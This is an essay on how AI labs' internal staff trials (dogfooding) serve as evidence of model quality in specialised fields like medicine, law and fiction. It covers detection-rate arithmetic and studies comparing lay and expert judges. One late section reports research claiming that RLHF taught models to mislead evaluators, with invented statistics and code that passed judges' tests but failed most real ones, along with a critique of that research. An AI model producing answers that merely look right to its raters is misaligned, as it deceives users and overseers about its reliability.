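# Dogfooding at AI labs as evidence of quality in specialised fields

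## What dogfooding is and where it enters the release of a model

Dogfooding is when a company's staff use its own product as a test of the product's quality. Software companies have done it since at least the 1980s, and the companies that build large AI models, usually called labs, do it too. Before a lab releases a model to the public, its employees write code with it, ask it questions and judge how good it is. Their judgment can affect whether the lab releases the model, and sometimes what it tells the public about the model.

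A programmer who tries a coding assistant can tell fairly quickly whether the code runs. Judging the answer is harder when the same programmer asks the same model about a drug interaction, a point of contract law or a proof in advanced mathematics, or asks it for a short story. The answer may read well, but the programmer may have no way of knowing whether it is good. The value of a favourable staff trial as evidence in such a field depends on who tried the model and what they knew about the subject, and the term "dogfooding" doesn't indicate either.

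### From pet food to operating systems

Nobody is sure where the name comes from. *Eating Your Own Dog Food* (Harrison, 2006), an editorial in *IEEE Software*, gives two stories. In one, the actor Lorne Greene advertised Alpo dog food on television, and the commercials stressed that he fed it to his own dogs. In the other, the president of Kal Kan Pet Food ate a can of the company's dog food every year at the shareholders' meeting. The phrase took hold at Microsoft in 1988, when the manager Paul Maritz sent an email titled "Eating our own Dogfood" to Brian Valentine, the test manager for a networking product, and challenged him to get more people inside the company to use the product.

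A few years later Microsoft built its Windows NT operating system this way. From February 1991 Dave Cutler, who led the project, insisted that its developers work on computers running the latest daily version of the unfinished system. It crashed a lot at first. A programmer whose code broke the system also stopped colleagues from working, and the embarrassment was a strong reason to fix it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth drew a similar lesson from TeX, his typesetting program. He wrote in 1989 that hundreds of improvements would never have happened if he had not programmed the system, used it heavily and written its manual himself.

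These trials were informative because the developers were, or closely resembled, the product's intended users, and because anyone using the product could recognise a failure such as a crash without special training.

Even so, the practice had critics in the software industry. In *Excessive dogfooding and zealotism*, Buytaert credits dogfooding with finding bugs and getting complaints fixed faster, then quotes Harrison on its problems. According to Harrison, engineers who use only their own company's tools tend to perpetuate the tools' faults, because they may not know of another approach. New colleagues who know other tools are pressured to agree that the company's product is better.

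The consultancy Kromatic writes in *Dogfooding*, a handbook chapter for product teams, that dogfooding generates ideas and finds obvious breakage but cannot validate a feature, because a company's team is not a representative sample of its users. People who made a product may unconsciously avoid the parts they know are weak, and they know it too well to run into the problems a newcomer would. Kromatic still recommends the practice, especially for products with AI features, because a team needs direct experience of where a model fails.

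### Four things that go by the name

At an AI lab, dogfooding can mean daily use, a spot check, a staff survey or a story told in public, and these produce very different evidence.

Daily use is the closest to what Microsoft did. Employees do their ordinary work with an unreleased version for days or weeks, and the record consists of the complaints they choose to make. Even employees who use a product every day may not be using the version customers have. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic promised that a larger share of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code, its programming tool. Staff had also been using a separate version for testing new features.

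A spot check, which labs also call a vibe check, is an informal session in which a tester talks to a model and reports an impression. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied the same habit among users at large by surveying 51 mostly technical people and collecting 40 public model comparisons. By their definition, the evaluator adapts both the input (what to ask and how to frame it) and the criteria for judging the response. For example, one person asks for an explanation that a beginner could follow and rewards clarity, while another hands over a broken program and rewards a repair that fits the rest of the code. Both may be sensible tests for the person who ran them, but they are hard to compare with each other or apply to anyone else.

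The criteria that Itzhak and colleagues catalogued include clarity, tone, fit with the user's workflow, trustworthiness and correctness. Their respondents picked correctness most often. In a specialised field, correctness also differs from the other criteria because the reader has to know the subject or look it up to judge it, whereas any careful reader can judge whether an answer is clear.

In a structured staff survey, a lab asks many employees the same questions, such as how much time a model saves them, and counts the answers. Unlike a spot check, the survey uses set questions, but it still relies on employees' own estimates.

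Executives and senior staff also tell stories in public about using their company's models. *Living One Model Ahead*, a newsletter essay (Liberty, 2026), quotes one from September 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming product Codex, wrote on X that the company's new model Astra had raised productivity so much that some plans had moved forward by six months. Sottiaux was talking about building software, a field the Codex team knows very well. But such stories become public because someone with a product to promote chooses to tell them, and an employee who found the model unremarkable has much less reason to post.

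### The checks before a release

Staff impressions are one input among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the others in detail. The company published it that May, after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The purpose of each check is easier to see by following one imaginary fault through all of them. Suppose a new version of a model has begun to give an outdated dose for a common drug, in clear and confident prose.

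OpenAI's list starts with offline evaluations, sets of test questions that the lab runs before any user sees the model. In 2025 these covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be. The tests are good for catching a loss of ability from one version to the next. Many need a reference answer, usually from experts, to score the model's answer against. They can reveal a wrong drug dose only if somebody has included that drug and its correct dose in the test set.

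Spot checks come next. Internal experts spend significant time with each new model to catch problems that automated tests and user statistics might miss. They ask whether the responses feel helpful and respectful, and whether they match the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. OpenAI acknowledged that this involves "judgment and taste". The testers would catch the outdated dose only if one of them happened to ask about the drug and knew the dose was outdated.

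Safety evaluations can block a launch. Most of them concern harm that a malicious user could do directly with the model, but OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, including questions about suicide and health, so these evaluations might catch the dose. However, OpenAI had used tests for hallucination (a model's confident statement of something false) more to track progress than to block releases. In the same post, it committed to treating hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch.

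For its most capable models, OpenAI added tests for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as red teaming, in which people look for a model's failures by trying to provoke them. It used both staff and outsiders to test for known harms and discover new ones. Whether a red team finds a wrong dose depends on who is in it, since a pharmacist might look for that sort of error but a security researcher probably would not.

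The last check is a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. An A/B test can show how a model does with real users, which internal testers cannot see. But a patient who is told the wrong dose in a friendly, well-organised answer has no obvious reason to rate it badly.

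Newer descriptions give internal use a more formal place. For Claude Code, Anthropic listed dogfooding alongside code review by people and machines, automated verification, and tests of single pieces of code and the whole product. For later changes that might make the model less capable, it promised a broader set of evaluations, a waiting period and a gradual rollout. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) each have a section on internal deployment. A system card is a lab's report on its tests of a model at release.

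This stage has a different purpose from the old vibe check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents limited internal use as a way to discover unwanted actions that fixed tests do not cover. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) also treats monitoring of internal deployment as a check on how the model behaves, alongside fixed evaluations and adversarial auditing. The accuracy of the model's medical answers is a separate matter, and the Astra card covers health in its own chapter, with a benchmark called HealthBench and simulated conversations about mental health.

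### Experts on models and experts on the subject

The "expert testers" who do OpenAI's spot checks are experts on models. OpenAI described them as "experienced model designers" who have internalised the Model Spec, and mentioned no other profession, such as medicine or law. They would probably know how the previous version handled a similar request, and notice when the new one is wordier or refuses more often.

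A domain expert is a person trained and practising in the field that the answer is about: a cardiologist for chest pain, a property lawyer for a lease. A lay judge is a person who rates an answer in a field where they have no professional training. Most model designers are lay judges as soon as the conversation leaves computing, however much they know about models. (Not all of them. An engineer who trained and still works part-time as a nurse is a domain expert on nursing questions. What matters is the match between the person and the question, and a spot check that ends in a general impression leaves no record of that match.)

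"Looks right to me" is informative only if the same person would have reacted differently to a wrong answer. That depends on their detection rate, the probability that they notice an error in an answer. For the outdated dose, a pharmacist's detection rate may be high and a model designer's close to zero. The designer would then have approved the answer whether or not the dose was right, so the approval is almost no evidence about the dose. The designer may well be better than the pharmacist at noticing a shift in the model's tone. Spot checks tend to combine both judgments into a single remark, that the model feels good, and listeners cannot tell which part rests on knowledge.

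Coding tools are well suited to dogfooding because a lab engineer who uses one all day is both an expert on code and one of the customers, much as the Windows NT developers were. The same engineer testing a tool for hospital pharmacists is neither an expert in pharmacy nor a customer.

### Putting other judges in place of staff

The obvious remedy is an expert panel, a group of domain experts who write test cases or grade answers under a fixed procedure. In medicine, the test case is often a vignette, a short written description of a patient's symptoms and history. Graders may use a rubric, a written list of criteria that each carry points. For a vignette about chest pain, a rubric might award ten points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and deduct ten for advising them to wait until morning. With a rubric, every grader checks for the same things, including omissions, which are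 easy to miss in a fluent answer.

Experts also disagree, so a panel's verdict needs a check of its own. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent judges give the same verdict on the same answer. The raw percentage can flatter a panel. If two judges each pass 90% of answers completely at random, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 for the shared passes, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for the shared fails). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that was left to gain:

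κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two such judges who agreed on 88% of answers would score (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Low agreement may mean that the rubric is vague, the graders are careless, or the field has no single right verdict. Two experienced editors can disagree about a short story without either being wrong, and there is hardly a reference answer for it.

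A panel of doctors can establish that advice is sound, but testing whether a worried parent will type in the right symptoms and understand the reply requires intended users. These are members of the group the product is meant for, such as patients, nurses or lawyers. Medical device regulators have had to decide whether a manufacturer's employees may stand in for intended users, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its answer in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The consultancy Exponent (2026) still treats that document as the final guidance and a newer FDA text on marketing submissions as its companion.

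The FDA allows employees to take part in formative evaluations, which are trials run while a device's design is still changing. It warns that their performance and opinions could mislead if they differ from the intended users, already know the device or hesitate to be candid. For the final validation test, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as health professionals and lay people. Employees should not take part in that test, except in the rare case where all users are necessarily employees, as with specialised service staff. The guidance is not binding and concerns the interfaces of medical devices, so it does not settle how a lab should test a chatbot. By its logic, though, a lab could use its own engineers to validate a tool that only they will use, but not a chatbot that answers patients.

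## What a good impression can prove, in theory

Using a product teaches a buyer more about some of its qualities than about others. Economists worked out a version of this distinction in the 1970s. Phillip Nelson (1970) separated search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they have to use first. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality a buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. Car repair is a typical case, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

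Whether something is a credence good depends on who is buying it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that a patient with medical training might be able to tell whether a treatment is necessary. Some evidence suggests that this knowledge matters. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, cite a study of the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. Doctors' families may also be healthier than other people, so the comparison doesn't prove that knowledge spared them surgery. Chiu and Karni also cite stronger evidence from a field experiment in Athens, where taxi drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours.

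An AI model doesn't fit into a single class, so it helps to sort its attributes separately, as *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) suggested for products. The price of a model is a search quality. Speed, crashes and tone are experience qualities, which anyone can judge by using the model for an afternoon. The correctness of specialised advice is a credence quality for a lay user, such as a model designer who asks about a drug dose.

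Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, make much the same distinction and model how it could affect competition between AI companies. In their model, a more reliable AI gives users a benefit v but makes them wait longer, which reduces the product's value to them by ℓ. Everyone notices the wait, but only a fraction λ of users understand the certificates or test reports that show the benefit, so users on average perceive the reliable product's advantage as λv − ℓ. If the benefit is worth 10, the wait takes away 3, and one user in five understands the reports, the reliable product is better by 7 but appears worse by 1. Zhang and colleagues had customers in mind, but staff comparing two versions of a model could make the same mistake if few of them can judge the answers.

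The comparison with car repair is limited because, in the standard theory, the mechanic knows whether the part was necessary and may lie about it. When programmers at a lab try a model on medical questions, perhaps nobody involved knows whether the answers are right, so a bad answer can go unnoticed without anyone being dishonest.

Long use does not necessarily solve the problem either. Biermann, Horton and Walter, in *Algorithmic advice as a credence good* (2022), asked 1,263 people to guess how many dots an image contained, with advice from an algorithm that guessed far too low. They concluded that people could not verify the algorithm's quality in that setting. In a later version of the study, *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), participants played 16 rounds. Those who saw an explanation of how the algorithm worked relied on it less, but their guesses were no better. Those who learned the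 true number of dots after each round made better guesses. Guessing dots is very different from medicine, and a designer knows much more about a model than a short explanation conveys. But learning the right answers helped participants, and an employee can ask a model medical questions for weeks without ever getting that feedback.

### The arithmetic of a clean run

In a clean run, a tester asks a model n questions and notices no errors. How much this proves depends on the tester's detection rate.

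Let p be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and s the tester's detection rate. For any one question, the chance that the answer is wrong and the tester notices is p × s. The chance that this doesn't happen is 1 − ps. If the questions are independent of each other, the chance that it doesn't happen n times in a row is:

chance of a clean run = (1 − ps)^n

Veterinary scientists use the same formula to decide whether a herd or a country is free of a disease when every test so far has been negative. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) review methods for showing that cattle are free of an infection, and describe the problem as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". In their version, p is the share of infected animals and s is the chance that the test detects an infected one.

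In this example, a domain expert and a lay judge each check the answers to 50 questions. The expert notices 90% of errors and the lay judge notices 20%. These rates are illustrative. Real rates vary with the field and the kind of error, and researchers have measured some of them.

| 50 answers, no error noticed | Domain expert (s = 0.9) | Lay judge (s = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a clean run if 10% of answers are wrong | 0.9% | 36% |
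| Chance of a clean run if 1% of answers are wrong | 64% | 90% |
| How strongly a clean run favours 1% wrong over 10% wrong | 71 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 95% upper bound on the share of wrong answers | 6.5% | 29% |

A model that gets 10% of answers wrong will make about five mistakes in 50 questions. An expert who spots 90% of mistakes has a 0.9% chance of noticing none, or (1 − 0.09)^50. A lay judge who spots 20% has a 36% chance, or (1 − 0.02)^50.

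The ratios in the third row show how far a clean run should change someone's mind. Suppose a sceptic thinks the model is four times as likely to have a 10% error rate as a 1% error rate. After the expert's clean run, the odds are 71 to 4 in favour of the 1% rate, a probability of about 95%. After the lay judge's clean run, they are 2.5 to 4, or about 38%, so the sceptic should still think the 10% rate is more likely.

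The upper bound is the highest error rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time. It is the value of p that solves (1 − ps)^n = 0.05. With a perfect detection rate, the answer is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. If none of 50 patients has a particular side effect, the upper bound on its true rate is about 6%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

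With an imperfect judge, the rule becomes 3/(ns), which gives 6.7% for the expert and 30% for the lay judge, close to the exact figures in the table. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing evidence on the harms of treatments, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was before drawing any conclusion from zero events, and the same question applies to a staff trial.

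Asking more questions can make up for a lay judge's lack of expertise only if the judge has the same 20% chance of noticing every error. In that case, by the formula, about 230 answers in which the lay judge finds no errors are worth as much as 50 in which the expert finds none. More likely, a few errors are obvious to anyone and the rest are invisible without training. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are obviously wrong and 8% are wrong in ways only an expert would recognise, and the developers then fix the obvious errors. The lay judge would now find no errors, however many questions they asked, while an expert would still notice about seven in every hundred answers.

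The formula also leaves out false alarms, where a judge objects to a correct answer. According to Meletis and colleagues, vets can usually ignore these because someone investigates every positive result until it is confirmed or shown to be false. A lab could do the same by sending every complaint to an expert. Without that check, a suspicious lay judge is no better than a trusting one. If someone objects to 20% of wrong answers and also to 20% of right ones, a clean run is not evidence of quality, because a perfect model and a terrible one are equally likely to produce it.

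Experts are also likely to miss rare errors. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, an expert who reads 50 answers will notice no dangerous ones about 96% of the time. Researchers can instead solve the formula for n in advance, as *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* does for animal diseases. Here the expert would need to read about 3,300 answers for a 95% chance of noticing at least one that is dangerous.

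This applies only to trials in which testers notice no errors. If a tester notices an error and someone confirms it, the model has made that error, whatever the detection rate. Lay staff can therefore find real faults in a medical model, even though their failure to find any proves little.

### Staff questions and staff reports

Even a perfect judge would learn only about the questions they asked. In a staff trial, p is the share of wrong answers to the staff's own questions, which may be quite different from what customers ask. An engineer might type a tidy question about one drug, while a patient describes three symptoms in the wrong order and forgets to mention another medicine. Suppose the model gets 1% of questions like the engineer's wrong and 10% of questions like the patient's. Even with a pharmacist as judge, a trial with the engineer's questions will probably find no wrong answers.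 It would not measure the error rate on the patient's questions.

The dot-guessing algorithm that Biermann and colleagues used shows how large this effect can be. It counted the dots in three small areas near the edges of an image and scaled up the count to estimate the total. Its estimates were unbiased when the dots were evenly spread, but far too low when they were crowded in the middle. Someone who had tried it only on images with evenly spread dots would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

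Meletis and colleagues list a similar assumption in disease surveillance, that every animal is equally likely to be sampled. They say it is usually false, but that vets can deliberately break it by testing the animals most at risk. Labs can similarly ask the questions a model is most likely to get wrong. In medicine, though, choosing those questions takes someone who knows where doctors make mistakes.

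Staff also have reasons to report success. They may own shares in the company, want the launch to go ahead, or like the colleagues who built the model. The FDA warned about a lack of candour among device makers' employees. Chiu and Karni trace the problem of credence goods partly to the same business diagnosing the fault and selling the repair. A lab that judges its own model is in a similar position. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that one old remedy is to separate doctors from pharmacies, so that doctors earn nothing from selling the drugs they prescribe.

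None of this shows how strong the pull is inside an AI lab. Some incentives go the other way, since an engineer who would have to fix a fault after the launch would much rather hear about it before. That is a reason to trust complaints in an internal bug tracker more than praise on social media.

However, even mild reluctance to complain can make a report much weaker. If the expert passes on only half of the errors they notice, the effective detection rate falls from 0.9 to 0.45. A model with a 10% error rate then has a 10% chance of a clean report, up from 0.9%. Selective publicity can be worse. If 20 lay judges each put 50 questions to that model, about seven will notice nothing wrong. If only those seven post about it, the public reads seven sincere, favourable reports and no unfavourable ones.

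### Ways for staff to check the answers

Staff can also look things up, which raises their detection rate by an amount that depends on how often they do it. If the lay judge looks up one answer in five, chosen at random, and catches 90% of the errors in those, their overall detection rate rises from 0.2 to 0.34 (0.2 × 0.9 for the answers they check, plus 0.8 × 0.2 for the rest). If they find no errors in 50 answers, the upper bound on the error rate is 17% instead of 29%, still well above the expert's 6.5%.

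In practice people look up the answers that seem doubtful rather than a random selection, and a model can state a wrong dose as smoothly as a right one. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier research showing that users may treat fluent, confident presentation as a sign of credibility even when it is unrelated to accuracy. So a lay judge, who can assess tone well, may skip a necessary check because the answer sounds confident.

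How hard an answer is to check also matters. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, models buyers who can pay to check an expert's recommendation, and finds that they gain nothing from the market when checking is prohibitively expensive. (They also gain nothing when it is free, because the expert then captures the whole benefit, but this doesn't apply to a staff trial.) Looking up the standard dose of a drug takes a minute, but working out whether it is safe for a patient with weak kidneys who takes four other drugs may take an afternoon, and a layperson may not know that the kidneys matter. Asking a second model is quicker, but helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

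Asking a specialist is a better option, and for medicine and law it may be the only good one. It works best when the specialist sees every answer or a random sample. If the lay judge forwards only the answers that look suspicious, the specialist never sees most of the errors. If the lay judge flags 20% of errors and the specialist confirms 90% of those, together they detect 18%, slightly less than the lay judge alone. Once a specialist has read all the answers, the evidence about correctness comes from the specialist, and the lab has run a small expert evaluation, even if it calls the exercise dogfooding.

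Staff trials work best when the output comes with its own check. An engineer who runs a program can see whether it crashes. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step of a formal proof for someone who knows little mathematics, although someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. For the faults that such a check covers, the detection rate is close to 1 and the tester's knowledge hardly matters. In the economists' terms, the check turns a credence quality into an experience quality.

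But running a program may not reveal its faults. Zhang and colleagues note that a program may fail only in edge cases. A billing program, for example, might work correctly for months and then charge the wrong amount on 29 February. Careful tests can find such faults, but people have to write the tests or review the code. Writing for MIT Sloan, Murray describes AI systems that produce more code than anyone can realistically audit, and companies that often release it anyway.

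Outside programming and formal mathematics, such checks cover much less. Software can confirm that a court case cited in a legal memo exists, but a lawyer has to judge whether the case supports the argument. Medical advice has no equivalent of running the program. Even a patient's recovery is weak evidence that the advice was good, since many patients recover regardless of the advice they get.

Literary fiction doesn't fit the formula well, because there is no clear p to estimate when experienced editors disagree. Readers know whether they enjoyed a story, but someone who has read little recent fiction may enjoy a stale imitation and mistake it for something new.

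The table below applies these distinctions to a staff tester who has no training in the field the answers are about.

| Quality of the model | Can the tester judge it? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price and advertised features | Yes | They are visible before use |
| Speed and crashes | Yes | Anyone can observe them during use |
| Tone and clarity | Mostly | The tester can react as an ordinary reader, though customers may react differently |
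| Whether code runs | Yes | Running it is the check |
| Whether code is correct in unusual cases | Partly | It depends on tests that cover those cases |
| Whether a formal proof is valid | Yes, with a proof checker | The software checks each step |
| Whether an informal proof is valid | Rarely | A gap in the argument can look like an ordinary step |
| Whether medical or legal advice is correct | Rarely | A wrong answer can look just like a right one |
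| Whether advice leaves out something important | Rarely | The tester has to know what belongs there |
| Whether a story is enjoyable | For themselves | Enjoyment comes with reading |
| Whether a story is original | Rarely | The tester needs to know what other writers have done |
| How often rare, dangerous errors occur | No | Even an expert would need thousands of answers |

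## Experiments comparing lay and expert judges

A lay judge's approval would be worth as much as a domain expert's if the two usually reached the same verdict on an answer. Several research teams have tested whether they do, in fields including dietetics, medicine and literary fiction. Most asked people which of two answers was better, a preference that mixes correctness with taste. Only a few recorded how often people accepted a wrong answer.

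### Dietitians, psychologists and an AI judge

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten lay users chose the better answer to each diet question, and ten clinical psychologists and ten lay users did the same for mental health. The researchers also told another model, GPT-4, to pick the better answer to each question. Many developers use a model as the judge because it is much cheaper than paying people.

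| Who agreed with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lay users with the AI judge | 80% | 80% |
| Experts with the AI judge | 64% | 60% |
| Lay users with an AI judge told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |
| Experts with an AI judge told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

Two judges who choose at random between two answers agree half the time. If chance agreement was 50% here, the lay users' 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6, and the psychologists' 60% gives only 0.2. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the models have learned lay preferences, because most of the people whose ratings shape them are lay users. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

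The table doesn't include how often lay users agreed with experts, the figure that matters most for a staff trial, and the other figures only put limits on it. In dietetics, lay users differed from the AI judge on 20% of choices and dietitians on 36%. Each choice had only two options, so when both differed from the judge, they agreed with each other. Lay users and dietitians therefore disagreed on between 16% and 56% of choices. The sample was also small, and the 16-point gap between the two groups amounts to four questions out of 25.

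The experts' written reasons help explain why they disagreed with the AI judge. One dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates and risk. A psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. The AI judge often missed problems like these. But some of the disagreement was about presentation, since the judge rewarded detail and the experts often wanted a shorter answer that wouldn't overwhelm a client. When asked only which answer was more accurate, the judge agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time and with the dietitians 56%.

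### What each group looks for

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users to write down what a good answer should contain. The lay users had received help from a dietitian, nutritionist or tutor. Participants wrote criteria for three requests in their field, first from the request alone and again after reading three AI answers to it.

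For a request about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted the answer to recommend products with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and of protein. A lay user wanted it to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. An answer could easily meet the lay user's criterion and still recommend a cereal that fails the dietitian's criteria.

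Dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about safe diets before reading the answers and 2.0 afterwards, while lay users wrote none at either stage. One dietitian added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Lay users thought of layout sooner, writing an average of 1.8 criteria about it before reading any answers, when dietitians had written none.

After reading the answers, all the groups also began to write criteria that described features the answers already had. This is a risk in a spot check, where a tester often has no criteria before seeing the answer. If an answer is neat and encouraging, the tester may decide that a good answer needs to be neat and encouraging. However, the researchers didn't test whether either group's criteria would catch more errors.

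An older experiment suggests a similar difference in priorities. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts, each with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare pairs of answers to Reddit questions and explain their choices. People wrote both answers in some pairs, and GPT-3 wrote one of the answers in others. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and made 260 judgments.

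Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from crowdworkers who had judged answers for an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was decisive in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers', while ease of understanding was decisive equally often in both sets. The crowdworkers had judged different questions and written shorter explanations, so they might have mentioned fewer things for those reasons. But they cited conciseness and specific detail more often than the experts, which shorter explanations wouldn't account for.

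The experts often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for larger groups of judges, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Law, chemistry and computing had only one expert each, so agreement couldn't be measured in those fields. Xu and colleagues don't regard the disagreement as a failure by the experts, because they could reach different verdicts by weighing accuracy, completeness and clarity differently. A lay judge who disagrees with one expert therefore hasn't necessarily missed an error.

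Verdicts on the same model also varied widely by field. The experts preferred GPT-3's answer to the human one in 90% of comparisons in economics and law but only 24% in history, where the questions were the most complex and the human answers the longest. An engineer with a history degree could have tested GPT-3 on history and formed an impression that was accurate for that field but wrong for economics.

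### Accepting poor medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring a lay detection rate in medicine. The researchers took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer such questions, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated whether each AI answer was accurate, with "maybe" as an option. By their combined scores, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy.

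In one experiment, 98 members of the public tried to tell the AI's answers from the doctors' and did no better than chance. In another, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers to be valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers.

So these lay judges rejected 13% of the poor AI answers and 5% of the good ones. Acceptance by one of them raised the odds that an answer was good by a factor of only 1.09 (0.95 / 0.87), while rejection raised the odds that it was poor by a factor of 2.6 (0.13 / 0.05). If a lab had staff like these and an expert to dismiss their false alarms, a run of 50 answers with no confirmed rejections would be compatible with a model that gave poor answers 45% of the time.

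There are reasons not to take the 13% literally. An answer could count as low-accuracy because most of the physicians chose "maybe", even if none called it wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. To test whether this mattered, Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to rate AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in quality. Three of the original physicians, who knew the source, rated the AI's answers significantly lower. Because these were different people, knowing the source may not fully explain the difference, but some of the answers that the public accepted may have been better than the low-accuracy label suggests.

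GPT-3 was also much weaker than the models of 2026, and the participants were only imagining themselves as patients. Still, most people accepted the low-accuracy answers, even though they came from an early model that was not especially persuasive.

A lay reader can also misunderstand a sentence that is true. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied generics, broad statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" that don't specify how many people they apply to. Chatbots often use them when summarising research. The team showed 18 research findings in different wordings to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine. Laypeople thought the generics applied to more people, and were more credible, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher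 ratings.

The statements came from journal articles, not chatbots, and had no correct rating. But the result suggests a kind of error that a staff trial could easily miss. An engineer might look up and confirm a statement about a drug, yet still believe it applies to patients whom the clinical trial excluded.

### Models trained on human approval

Lay judges also influence how models behave, because many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training steers the chatbot towards answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, this could teach the chatbot to give wrong answers that look right.

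*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure that effect on two tasks, answering questions about a long passage and writing programs. People judged answers that small open models gave before and after the training. The 35 judges for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and had three minutes per answer. The ten judges for the programming task were computing or engineering students who knew Python. They had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests.

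The tasks also used different training signals. For reading, the signal came from two models of human judgment, one trained on verdicts about similar answers and the other on general user preferences. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for what a person would check.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
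| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more correct, but people approved of their answers more often. The programming students' detection rate for faulty programs fell from about 70% to 52%. Code is supposed to be easier to judge because testers can run it, but the students usually wrote only a few simple tests, which faulty programs from the trained model tended to pass. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. In the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and arguments that were more consistent than before.

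Later work has weakened the claim about training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but Wen and colleagues' figures are not a reliable estimate of the effects of ordinary RLHF.

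The figures are still informative about the judges. The bugs that Chandna and colleagues describe affected how the models learned to write such answers, but the judges who accepted them were real people, whom the researchers paid more for correct verdicts. The same people, with the same time limits, missed many more errors when the errors looked different. A detection rate therefore depends on both the judge and the model, and a tester who was good at catching the old version's mistakes may be worse at catching the new one's.

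Wen and colleagues write that developers can usually spot-check a few examples to tell when a model is performing badly despite good scores, but that this may fail when the errors are persuasive, because developers can be misled too. The experiment didn't compare more and less skilled judges, so it doesn't show whether domain experts would have been misled less often.

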